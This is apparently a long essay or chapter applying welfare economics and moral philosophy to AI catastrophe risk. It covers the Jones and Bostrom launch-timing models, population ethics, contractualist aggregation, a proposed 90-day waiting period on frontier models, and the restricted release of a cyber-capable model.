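In that model, AI arrives whatever happens, and the only choice is how much to spend on safety. In an earlier model, from *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), the choice is how long, if at all, to use a dangerous AI. Jones supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He chose the 10% to give AI the benefit of the doubt, and says he made up the 1%.

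A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times the assumed average consumption of $40,000. Running the AI for another year therefore brings a loss worth 6% of consumption (1% × 6) and a gain of 10%, so it is worth doing. But as people get richer, they care less about extra consumption and would give up more of it for another year of life. They should stop running the AI when a year of life is worth ten times their consumption, because the loss then equals the gain.

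How soon they reach that point depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which the elasticity in the distributional weights measures.

| Elasticity | Years of using the AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times as high | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times as high | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times as high | 2% |

With the value of 1.4 that the US government chose for its weights in 2023, the same formula gives just under ten years and a 9% risk. An appraiser who uses 1.4 to compare rich and poor people should have a reason for using a different number here.

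The yearly risk matters just as much. If it is 2% instead of 1%, the first year costs 12% of consumption, which is more than the gain, so people should never start. Doubling this invented number lowers the tolerable risk from a third to zero, even for those who value extra consumption most.

People would also accept different levels of risk. Jones notes that poor people have more to gain from higher consumption and should be more willing to gamble for it than rich people. In an article by SIEPR, Stanford University's institute for economic policy, he worries that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. They would then impose a risk that most people would refuse.

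The model has one large exception. If AI also lengthens lives, people may reasonably accept much larger risks, because they would be risking years of life to gain more years of life, and extra years lose value more slowly than extra consumption.

### When the prize is a longer life

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes that exception much further. He counts only people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a superintelligence under human control would cure ageing, so everyone would have the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years.

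Suppose the choice is between launching now, with probability *x* that everyone dies, and never launching. Launching gives a longer life on average if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If success would add only 20 years, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, it would rise to 67%.

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, so doing without superintelligence isn't safe either. He recognises that few people would toss a coin to double their remaining life or die at once. If later years count slightly less than earlier ones, as in some health research he uses, the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe falls only from 97% to about 93%. It falls to 50% for someone who thinks 1,400 years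 would be only twice as good as 40.

Hardly anyone has to choose between now and never, so the more useful part of the paper is about how long to wait. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but one in 40 people dies each year in the meantime. If *p* is the risk of launching today and safety work lowers it at a steady rate *r*, the best wait in years is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m₀* + *r*) ÷ (*m₀* − *m₁*)],

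where *m₀* is the yearly risk of death now, 1/40, and *m₁* is the risk after a successful launch, 1/1,400. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. It amounts to a simple rule, which is to launch as soon as the risk has fallen to (*m₀* − *m₁*) ÷ (*m₀* + *r*). The table applies it to several cases.

| Risk of launching today | Risk falls by 1% of itself a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
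|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Wait 7 months |
| 20% | Launch at once | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch at once | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 80% | Wait 14 years | Wait 14 years | Wait 4.6 years |
| Launch when risk reaches | 69% | 19% | 3.4% |

The rule favors a long wait only when safety improves at a moderate pace. If safety improves very quickly, a short wait is enough. The rule accepts a 50% chance of extinction when safety improves by only 1% a year, because more people would die of other causes during a longer wait than the wait would save from the disaster.

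Other assumptions change the delays, but most are still not very long. If people value each later year 3% less than the one before, the wait in the 20% case with 10% progress rises from 8 months to 2.6 years. Waiting is usually less attractive if life after the launch would be better, but people who are cautious about gambling with their lives have more reason to wait.

Bostrom also doubts that safety work proceeds at a steady rate. Researchers can learn more once they have the actual system to examine, and they will probably find the easiest improvements in the first months. In that version of the model, the best plan is often to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years before using it widely. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Safety tests improve the plan further, because developers can then launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait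 if it keeps failing.

He says his calculations don't by themselves support any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Development might move to a less careful country or to the military. Computing power might keep growing during the pause, so that AI advances in a sudden jump when it ends. A temporary halt might also become permanent.

### The old, the young and the worst off

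An average of 40 remaining years hides a conflict between people of different ages. Suppose that launching today has a 50% risk, and that each year of delay reduces the risk to 90% of its previous level. By the same formula, an 80-year-old with 8 years left should want to launch at once, while a 20-year-old with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years.

| | Life expectancy if launched at once | Life expectancy after a wait of 12.7 years |
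|---|---|---|
| 80-year-old | 700 years | 254 years |
| 20-year-old | 700 years | 996 years |

Neither date is a Pareto improvement over the other. The 20-year-old could offer the 80-year-old money to wait, but the 80-year-old has only a one in five chance of living until the later date.

Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off favours an earlier launch. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose if things go badly and more to gain if they go well, and many of them can't wait for better odds. He concludes that poor people probably wouldn't want a longer wait even though poor countries have younger populations, because poor people still have fewer years left on average.

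Bostrom's argument depends on how one decides who is worse off. If it is the people with the fewest years left, the old get priority and the launch should come sooner, but if it is those who have lived the shortest time, the young get priority and it should come later. Bostrom rejects the second measure, using the example of a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a drug that would let either of them live to 50. There is only one dose, and the younger one doesn't seem to have a stronger claim to it.

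A related view is that everyone should get about 70 years of life, and that later years matter much less. This would justify a considerably longer wait, since most old people have already had their share and the young have not. Bostrom thinks the view is popular mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which a successful launch is supposed to cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year to have excellent health.

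This case for speed has two weaknesses. First, it assumes that poor people will get the new treatments. A poor person with 40 years left who expects a successful launch to add only 20 should accept a risk of at most 33%, while a rich person who expects 1,400 years should accept up to 97%. Second, a failed launch would kill every child alive. Anyone who gives priority to the people whose whole lives go worst, judged by how those lives actually turn out, must give great weight to a five-year-old who dies at five.

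### Objections to the life-expectancy test

A much-discussed objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom writes that the risk of catastrophe can also stand for the share of humanity expected to die. A 97% chance that everybody dies is then equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people, provided that the survivors get 1,400 years each. In both cases the average life expectancy is 3% of 1,400, or 42 years, slightly better than 40. But hardly anyone would agree to kill 7.8 billion people so that the other 240 million could live for a very long time.

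There are good replies to this. Killing people deliberately is different from allowing a risk that everyone shares, and a plan with a few lucky survivors creates a huge inequality that extinction does not. The 97% is also only the point where average life expectancy stops rising, so it was never meant as an acceptable level of risk. But these replies appeal to rights, fairness and the distribution of outcomes, which the life-expectancy test doesn't measure. If those things matter when 97% of people are certain to die, they presumably also matter when everyone has a 97% chance of dying. And if future generations count at all, the certain death of 97% is the less bad of the two, because the survivors could have children.

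In the essay *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper leaves out most of what people want. He suspects that an ordinary person, asked how much risk of extinction they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd and wouldn't accept even 1%. He offers no survey, and it would be worth doing one. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for their families, but thinks it roughly cancels out because the young care about their grandparents and the old care about their grandchildren. Häggström replies that he also cares about people who aren't born yet, and that the paper ignores this preference even though it belongs to someone alive today.

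He also thinks nobody should launch a superintelligence without asking the rest of the world. He considers requiring everyone's consent too strict, because it would amount to a ban, so he proposes requiring the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. A majority could still impose the risk on a minority, so this wouldn't make the launch a Pareto improvement. But the requirement would at least prevent a few executives who are unusually willing to take risks from deciding for everybody.

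Comparing a launch with never launching also makes high risks look better than they should, because never launching is an unlikely baseline. If ordinary medical research would raise remaining life expectancy to 200 years anyway, the limit on acceptable risk falls from 97% to 86%. If the realistic alternative is to launch ten years later at a much lower risk, the limit for launching now is lower still. Bostrom's own timing model confirms this, with a limit of 19% when safety improves by 10% a year.

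### Counting people who don't exist yet

In Jones's spending model, the best yearly spending is 15.8% of national income even when Jones counts only the present generation. It rises to 29.5% when he also counts one future generation of the same size.

Future people make more difference to the timing of a launch, because people who aren't born yet don't die while the world waits. In the earlier case of a 20% risk that falls by 10% of itself each year, Bostrom's formula recommends a wait of 8 months. If we add one future person for every living person, and assume each will live 1,400 years if humanity survives the launch, the best wait rises to about 7 years. For someone who cares only about whether humanity survives, and who thinks other dangers have a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying it each year, the best wait is about 29 years. Most people who are now middle-aged would get little or nothing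 from a launch that late.

The number of future people could be far larger than that. Häggström quotes a 2013 paper in which Bostrom himself valued a cut in extinction risk of a millionth of one percentage point at no less than 100 million lives. That implies at least 10 million billion future lives. If each is valued at $10 million, the 90-day rule would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of extinction by one in seven trillion. No one can tell whether a rule lowers or raises the risk by that much, so an appraiser can learn very little from a total that includes so many people.

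There is also a serious argument for leaving future people out of the count. If a couple decide not to have a child, it seems odd to say that they have harmed someone, because no child has lost anything. On this view, extinction is terrible because of what it does to the people it kills, and the absence of later generations makes it no worse. Philosophers who disagree often point out that we think it wrong to create a person whose life would be nothing but suffering. If a terrible life counts against creating someone, defenders of the view need to explain why a good life doesn't count in favour.

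An appraiser doesn't always have to settle whether to count future people. A sensible procedure is to calculate the total for people alive now, then again with a moderate number of future people included. Many safety measures will pass both times. Where the results differ, as they do for a wait of several decades, the government has to make the moral choice openly rather than leave it to the analyst's assumptions.

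### Why the Pareto criterion doesn't help

In the 90-day example, the levy made the rule a Pareto improvement by compensating the people who would otherwise have lost. The same approach fails for a catastrophe, most obviously because nobody can pay the dead. A person's family can receive money after a fatal accident, but after an extinction nobody is left to make or receive the payment.

The remaining option is to pay people in advance for bearing the risk. Each person would need at least $100,000 to accept a 1% risk of death, so a developer who wanted to impose that risk on 300 million residents would have to pay them at least $30 trillion before the launch, which no company could afford. If the developer launched without paying and the model turned out to be harmless, the residents would have borne the risk without compensation. If the model killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue,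 so the threat of lawsuits does little to discourage the worst risks.

Payment in advance also becomes less useful as the risk rises, because people benefit from the money only if they live to spend it. An appraiser can therefore apply the Kaldor–Hicks test to small risks beforehand, but not to the deaths afterwards, because no sum would fully compensate the people who died.

The second difficulty concerns people who will be born later. The Pareto criterion compares how well off each person is in two situations, so it works only for people who exist in both. Who is born depends on which egg and sperm meet, so a couple who conceived a month later would have a different child. Releasing or delaying an important AI model changes people's jobs, where they live, whom they meet and when they have children. After a few generations, the population would consist of entirely different people from those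 who would have existed under the other choice.

The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the *non-identity problem* in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. Suppose a hurried launch does lasting damage, so people born in 2150 live to 50, whereas after a careful launch people born that year would have lived to 90. The hurried launch seems clearly worse. Yet the people who live to 50 would never have existed if the launch had been careful. If their lives are worth living, the hurried launch didn't make any of them worse off, so none of them counts as a burdened party under a Pareto test.

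The same reasoning applies to complaints against safety measures. If a long delay makes the world of 2150 poorer, nobody born in that world can say that the delay made them worse off than they would have been. The criterion therefore provides no objection to either policy on behalf of anyone born that late, however large the difference between the two futures.

Parfit thought we should give up the idea that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. He suggested that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live have worse lives than the others would have had. This gives the natural answer about 2150, but it doesn't cover extinction, where the numbers differ. Adding up everyone's well-being would cover such cases, but it has the unwelcome result that a vast population whose lives are barely worth living could count as better than a smaller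 one whose lives are excellent. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't avoid this difficulty, because it starts from a fixed list of people.

The Pareto criterion is still of some use for people alive now. Jones writes that without intervention, the outcome of AI companies' decisions is almost certainly Pareto inefficient, because those decisions have large negative externalities. If he is right, some combination of safety rules and payments would improve everyone's prospects. Finding that combination still requires estimating the risk and how much each rule would reduce it.

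### The waiting period that Amodei proposed

These calculations now apply to a real proposal. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out principles for a law on the most advanced AI. One is a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer couldn't use a much more capable model to improve its successors' abilities. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the developer could still use the model for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.

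The aim is to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build even better ones. This already happens to some extent. According to The Straits Times, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version of the wait.

Users would lose little at first, because the developer could still sell the new model during the wait. The wait would mainly hurt developers, whose research would slow down, and anyone who would have benefited from getting more advanced models sooner.

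The delay to those later models could be longer than the wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is limited because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent evidence, because both come from models by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland writes for.

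About 21 million people worldwide would die during a 126-day delay. On Bostrom's optimistic assumptions, an earlier superintelligence would have saved most of them if the launch went well. The table shows how far the risk of catastrophe would have to fall during the delay for the average living person to gain, and how far it would fall if safety improved by 10% a year.

| Risk before the delay | Fall needed | Fall at 10% progress a year |
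|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.80 percentage points | 0.18 |
| 20% | 0.67 percentage points | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.41 percentage points | 1.79 |

On these assumptions, the wait fails at a 5% risk, only just passes at 20% and passes easily at 50%. It does much better on Jones's approach, which values the reduction in risk but doesn't count lives that AI might save. On that approach, a fall in risk of 0.01 percentage points would be worth $1,000 to each resident, or $300 billion in a country of 300 million. The result therefore depends as much on whether we should expect superintelligence to cure ageing soon after it arrives as on the risk of catastrophe. Giving moderate weight to future generations would also help the wait to pass.

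Amodei objects to treating the risk as a fixed probability, because it depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it. This is a fair criticism of any calculation that starts with a single number. The value of a waiting period also depends on how developers use it. If they spend the 60 days finding faults in the new model and improving their safeguards, the risk could fall much faster than 10% a year. If they simply wait, the delay may postpone the model's benefits while hardly reducing the risk.

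He rejects stopping or pausing development, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland welcomes the waiting period but thinks it is far too short. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years, and that waiting that long would probably require an agreement with China. The two disagree about how quickly safety research reduces the risk. The models can't be used to settle this because that rate is one of their inputs.

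## Individual claims that a larger total may not outweigh

A government that judges policies by total welfare will sometimes have to tell a person that their ruin was worthwhile because millions of others each gained a little. Many philosophers think that person is owed a better justification. John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarians treat a society as if it were one person. Someone who has a bad tooth pulled accepts the pain because they will also get the relief, but when a government burdens one person to help others, the relief goes to somebody else. Robert Nozick argued similarly in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that there is no larger being whose gains make up for its losses, only different people with their own lives. Philosophers call this the *separateness of persons*.

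The objection doesn't settle what an appraiser should do when every option hurts someone. Its supporters disagree about this, mainly over how much the number of people affected should matter.

### Refusing to count

Taurek (1977) takes the strictest view in *Should the Numbers Count?* He imagines six people who will die without a drug. One, David, needs the whole supply, and the other five need a fifth of it each. Taurek would toss a coin to give each of the six an even chance of living, and he would do the same if there were fifty others instead of five.

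Taurek thinks that if someone told David five deaths are worse than one, David could fairly ask, "Worse for whom?" Each of the five would lose one life, just as David would, and nobody would suffer a loss five times as large. In the same way, many people each having a mild headache doesn't mean that anyone has a migraine.

Taurek also argues that if David owned the drug, he could keep it without wronging the other five. Since a bystander may care about David as much as David does, Taurek concludes that a bystander who owned the drug could give it to David, and therefore has no duty to save the five. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, questions the step from David to the bystander. People may be allowed to give extra weight to their own lives and bodies, but a bystander who doesn't know any of the six has no such excuse. Parfit also replies that more people should count for more because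 each person has equal weight.

A government is supposed to be like the impartial bystander, and it would be very strange for a regulator to toss a coin between saving 3,000 people and saving one. But one can agree with Taurek about the headaches and still want to save the larger number of lives.

### Comparing complaints one at a time

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) tries to explain why a larger total may not outweigh an individual's claim. On his view, known as *contractualism*, an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a rule only on their own behalf, so they can't pool their complaints. Roughly, someone applying this view finds the strongest complaint that any one person has against each option, and chooses the option for which that complaint is weakest.

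*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) retells Scanlon's best-known example. Jones lies in the transmitter room of a television station, receiving extremely painful electric shocks. Freeing him would require interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, which would upset millions of viewers. Scanlon thinks we should free Jones however many people are watching, because no viewer has a complaint anywhere near as strong as his. Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, a blog post written during that year's tournament, doubts (perhaps not very seriously) that most people share this conviction.

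When individual claims are equally strong, the number of people on each side can still decide between them. Suppose a lifeguard can save either one swimmer or five others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* describes how a contractualist can justify saving the five. If the lifeguard would toss a coin to choose between one swimmer and one other, and would still toss it when four more people need saving alongside the second swimmer, each of those four can complain that the lifeguard is acting as if they weren't there.

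The method works less well when complaints are unequal but all serious. In one of Parfit's later examples, a woman called Blue and a million other people will all die at 30 unless we help. We can give Blue 40 more years, or give all of them 5 more years. Blue would lose 35 years under the second option, while each of the others would lose 5 under the first. Comparing complaints one at a time therefore favours Blue, even though the others would together lose 5 million years of life, and Parfit thought this result clearly wrong.

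### Adding only the claims that are close enough

Many people would save a large number from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, but would save that person rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, defends a compromise that fits both judgements, called Aggregate Relevant Claims. The strength of each person's claim depends on what they stand to lose, and a claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest individual claim competing with it. The decision-maker adds up the claims that count and chooses the option that satisfies the larger total.

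Utilitarians reply that a view that disregards claims much weaker than their competitors can rank options in a circle. Suppose death counts as a loss of 10, being permanently bedridden as 5 and a broken leg as 0.6, and a claim counts only if it is at least a tenth as strong as its strongest competitor. A regulator can prevent one death, three people being bedridden, or thirty broken legs. When the options are compared in pairs, preventing the three bedridden cases beats preventing the death (15 to 10), and preventing the broken legs beats preventing the bedridden cases (18 to 15). But preventing the death beats preventing the broken legs, because a loss of 0.6 is too small to count against a loss of 10.

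| Choice | Claims that count | Better option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 death or 3 people bedridden | 10 against 15 | Prevent 3 people being bedridden |
| 3 people bedridden or 30 broken legs | 15 against 18 | Prevent 30 broken legs |
| 30 broken legs or 1 death | 0 against 10 | Prevent 1 death |

If all three options are open, the broken legs don't count, because a death is at stake, and the regulator should help the three people who would be bedridden. But if the death can no longer be prevented, the regulator should prevent the broken legs instead. It is odd that losing an option the regulator wasn't going to choose should change what it ought to do.

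Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, accepts that views of this kind produce circular rankings but still assumes that one of these views is right, because the alternatives seem worse. A utilitarian, for example, has to let Jones suffer if enough people are watching the match. An appraiser who accepts circular rankings should at least compare all the options together, because the result of comparing them in pairs could depend on the order of the comparisons.

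### Would these views forbid driving?

A more practical objection concerns risk. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that many supposed alternatives to adding up harms still add them up under a different name, and that the rest work only in a few odd cases. She writes that these remaining alternatives "would rule out all action" if applied to ordinary activities that carry some risk.

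In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a careful driver kills a man called Bob in an accident that is nobody's fault. Bob benefited from cars all his life, but his early death harmed him more than cars had helped him. Nobody who had to live without cars would lose as much as he did, so Bob seems able to reject any rule that permits driving. The same objection seems to apply to almost every useful activity in a large city, because each eventually kills someone by accident.

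One response is to judge the rule by Bob's prospects before the accident, when he had a tiny risk of dying and large, nearly certain benefits. This doesn't work for Jeb, an Amish farmer who wants nothing to do with modern technology but lives under a flight path and faces a small risk of being killed by falling debris. Contractualists can reply that Jeb should consider a broader rule that lets everyone pursue their own way of life even if that creates small risks for others. He benefits from that rule because it protects his farm as well as other people's flights.

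Residents who don't use an AI model are in Jeb's position, since they share the model's risk and get nothing from it. The broader rule gives them a reason to accept a risk about as large as the ones they impose on others by driving or heating their homes, but much less reason to accept a 1% chance of extinction.

### The 90-day rule before and after the event

Contractualists disagree about when to measure a complaint. *Ex ante* contractualists look at each person's prospects before anyone knows what will happen, and *ex post* contractualists look at how people's lives turn out. Scanlon took the ex post view in 1998 but has since moved away from it.

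Johann Frick is the best-known defender of the ex ante view. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) sets out Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless a government vaccinates them. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. If full health is worth 10 and life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, the risky vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for each child. Frick would choose it, because anyone thinking only of a single child would choose it for that child, and the same is true for every child. About a thousand children will die, but the government can tell every family that it did what was best for their child given what it knew.

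An ex post contractualist would choose the safe vaccine. Some child will almost certainly die from the risky one, and that child's complaint is stronger than any complaint about a paralysed leg. (Teresa's choice between two medicines, in the example from Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, raises the same problem with only two children.)

The 90-day rule does well on the ex ante view as long as it ruins nobody. In the earlier figures, the new model is worth $1,000 to each user. An immediate release exposes every resident to $300 worth of risk, and the testing reduces this to $200. The table leaves out the developer's owners and compares each option with the one that is best for the person complaining.

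| Option | Strongest complaint | Size |
|---|---|---|
| No release | A user | $700 |
| Immediate release | A non-user | $300 |
| Release after 90 days | A non-user | $200 |

The strongest complaint is weakest if the developer releases the model after the wait, so ex ante contractualists would support the rule.

Now suppose the wait also bankrupts a small company that depends on the new model. Its founder loses her business, her house and her savings, which is a tenth as bad for her as dying would be. If death counts as 10, her loss is 1. Each resident has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of being saved by the wait, so a resident's complaint against an immediate release is 10 ÷ 100,000, or 0.0001. The founder's complaint is 10,000 times stronger. Adding only the claims that are close enough to hers in strength wouldn't help the residents, because theirs are far weaker. An appraiser who considered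 only ex ante complaints would have to reject a rule that prevents 3,000 expected deaths.

If complaints are assessed after the event, the result is the opposite. Without the wait, about 3,000 more people die, and each of them has a complaint ten times as strong as the founder's. Ex post contractualists would therefore insist on the wait. But, as with driving, they would then have trouble justifying any release. Even after testing, the model adds a risk of 2 in 100,000, which would kill about 6,000 people. Each of them could object to the release, and no user would lose nearly as much by going without the model.

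### Does it matter whether we know who will be hurt?

On the ex ante view, whether a rule passes can also depend on what the appraiser happens to know. Suppose 20,000 founders depend on the new model, and the wait will ruin one of them, but nobody can tell which. Each founder's complaint is then 1 ÷ 20,000, or 0.00005, half as strong as a resident's. The rule now passes, although it still ruins one founder.

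Rüger argues against Frick's view with a similar case. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes you choose where he shoots. If he shoots at the one weak box, the person inside will die. If he shoots at the 25 strong boxes, the people inside will be injured, and their well-being will fall from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, any contractualist will say you should spare her. If the boxes are opaque, shooting at the weak one gives each hostage an expected well-being of about 9.62, compared with 9.52 for shooting at the strong ones. An ex ante contractualist would then let the villain kill whoever is in the weak box. Rüger sees no reason why opaque glass should change the answer, and it is hard to think of one.

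Steuwer offers a position between the two camps. Suppose a dust cloud will kill the one person in California with a certain genetic trait. Nobody knows who that is, but the person already exists and faces certain death, so Steuwer would count their complaint in full. If a giant roulette wheel will choose the victim at random, nobody faces certain death beforehand, so he would count each person's complaint as small. By this reasoning, patients with a rare condition have full complaints against a medical model that will always give them the wrong dose, while people whom an AI system might kill in a truly random accident have only small ones. The distinction makes some sense, but an appraiser will rarely know which kind of accident to expect.

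Frick's reply, according to Francis, is that individual complaints are only one part of morality and that reasons of well-being can sometimes outweigh them. Frick could therefore still support the 90-day rule despite the founder's complaint. Francis answers that if reasons of well-being can give the right result in such cases, they may be able to do so without the complaints.

### When everyone shares the same fate

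*Intertwined Fates and Why Ex-Ante Contractualism Cannot Handle Them* (Ossenkopp, 2026) raises a further objection to views like Frick's. Shared fates also cause trouble for ex post contractualists. Steuwer imagines releasing a gas that has a 1 in 40 million chance of killing all 40 million people in California. The expected number of deaths is one, as with the roulette wheel, which is certain to kill somebody. But the gas will probably kill nobody, and even the person who ends up worst off has only a 1 in 40 million chance of dying, so there is no strong complaint to anticipate.

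The same thing happens if the AI model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone. No resident has a complaint larger than 0.0001, whether we look at named individuals or at whoever turns out worst off. The ruined founder would therefore win on both views, although ex post contractualists would side with the residents if the same 3,000 expected deaths came from separate accidents. Following this reasoning would mean taking less care to prevent extinction than to prevent scattered deaths, which seems like a good reason to reject it.

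Francis proposes a way to avoid this result. In his example, a hundred Texans will certainly die unless we save them, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that eight million New Yorkers will die unless we save them instead. On the most common versions of both views, we should save the Texans, because each New Yorker's claim is too small to count. Francis would save the New Yorkers, since that prevents 800 expected deaths rather than 100. He decides whether a claim counts by how bad the harm would be if it happened, and uses the probability only to decide how much weight it gets.

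On this approach, the residents' claims count against the founder's because they are claims not to die. Together they weigh 300 million × 0.0001, or 30,000, against her 1, so the rule passes easily. The slight annoyance of a billion users at the wait still couldn't outweigh one death. Steuwer had earlier objected to treating tiny risks of death this way. Calling an ambulance slightly endangers other people, so if we could save only one of two dying patients, we would have to save the one who didn't need an ambulance. This result is awkward but seems much easier to accept than neglecting extinction.

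### Which burdens are serious enough

Lost profit is usually the weakest complaint. A founder who owned a tenth of the leading developer would lose $450 million in the earlier example, but she would still be very rich. Investors can also choose whether to put their money into a risky industry, and Scanlon thinks that having had a good opportunity to avoid a burden weakens a person's complaint about it. In his example, a city has to remove hazardous waste and warns everybody to stay indoors. Someone who climbs over the barriers to have a look can't complain much about the damage to their lungs. Investors who knew that safety rules were likely are in a somewhat similar position, while residents can't avoid the model's risk. The comparison doesn't work for people who invested before anybody was discussing such rules.

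A lost livelihood is more serious, and an appraiser shouldn't ignore it just because the total is large. But on the figures used here, more than 30,000 founders would have to be ruined to outweigh 3,000 deaths. Money can also repair much of the damage to a founder, but not to someone who has died.

Losing medical help can be as serious as the danger a safety rule is meant to prevent. Suppose 10,000 patients with a rare disease each face an extra 1% risk of death during the wait, because the new model would have helped doctors treat them. A patient's ex ante complaint is then 0.1, a thousand times as strong as a resident's. The wait still prevents 3,000 deaths and causes only 100. But if hospitals could use the model under supervision without much danger to anyone else, the patients could reasonably reject a rule that didn't allow it. In a case like this, comparing complaints is most useful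 for improving the rule. Someone who looked only at the total might overlook the patients, because 100 deaths change it by only a few per cent.

Lost liberty is harder to measure. A 90-day wait to sell a product is a fairly minor restriction, but sending researchers to prison for publishing their work is not. How a rule treats people also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a rule that assigns burdens by race with one that assigns the same burdens at random. People can reject the racist rule because it fails to respect them, even though its burdens are no heavier. Similarly, a security rule that barred every foreign-born engineer from AI laboratories would be objectionable even if they all quickly found other jobs. Nozick would go further and treat many rights as limits that no total can override, though he allowed governments to prohibit some risky activities if they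 compensated the people affected.

### Does a company have a complaint of its own?

If a loss matters because of how it affects the person who suffers it, a company has no complaint of its own. Taurek writes that he cares about a person losing an arm because that person will miss it. A company can't miss its profits, though its owners, employees and customers may. Contractualists also require people to object on their own behalf, so an executive can't add up the losses of a million shareholders and present them as one $4.5 billion complaint.

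The strength of the complaint therefore depends on who owns the company. If pension funds spread the shareholders' loss over 100 million residents, nobody has a strong complaint. If a family has all its savings in a small developer, a much smaller total loss could give its members a very strong one. This follows from judging a loss by what happens to people rather than by total profits.

A company's owners and staff can also complain about unfair treatment, even if they don't lose much. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a lawn will survive as long as at least 90% of people keep off it. If a privileged group gets permission to walk on it, everyone else can object, even if they would prefer that nobody walked on it. The 90-day rule, as described, covers only the leading developer. If rivals have equally powerful models, the developer's owners and staff can reasonably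 ask why their competitors don't have to wait. Applying the rule to every model above a certain level of capability would resolve that complaint without reducing their loss.

### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, it burdened the users it left out. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company feared it would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists 12 launch partners, including Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws, so those left out lacked a tool that could have helped them protect their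 own systems.

Whether they were worse off overall depends on what attackers would have done with a general release. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 10,000 hospitals and a quarter have security staff who could use the model well. The table shows each hospital's yearly risk of a serious attack.

| | 2,500 hospitals with security staff | 7,500 hospitals without | Expected attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
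| General release | 1% | 3% | 250 |
| No hospital has access | 2% | 2% | 200 |
| Only hospitals with security staff have access | 1% | 2% | 175 |

Restricting the model to a small group results in 50 fewer attacks than a general release, but it doubles the risk for the burdened users, who are patients at the hospitals with security staff. Patients at the other hospitals would have an equally strong complaint against a general release, since it would raise their risk by the same one percentage point. There are more of these patients, so a contractualist who lets numbers break ties would support the restriction.

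Giving access to the hospitals with security staff would be better still, and nobody in the example would be worse off than under the narrower restriction. The patients at those hospitals could therefore reasonably object to being left out. Their objection would fail if wider access made it much easier for attackers to obtain the model. A 0.25-percentage-point increase in every hospital's risk would cancel the benefit.

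Anthropic took several steps that would weaken such complaints. It promised to share what it learned with the rest of the industry, committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. When a partner fixes a flaw in widely used software, everyone who installs the fix is safer. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that the company later invited about 150 more organisations. That still left out nearly every hospital, local government and small business, and a bank without access could ask why JPMorganChase had it. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* is more sceptical of Anthropic's motives and compares its publicity about the danger to OpenAI's promotion of GPT-2 in 2019.

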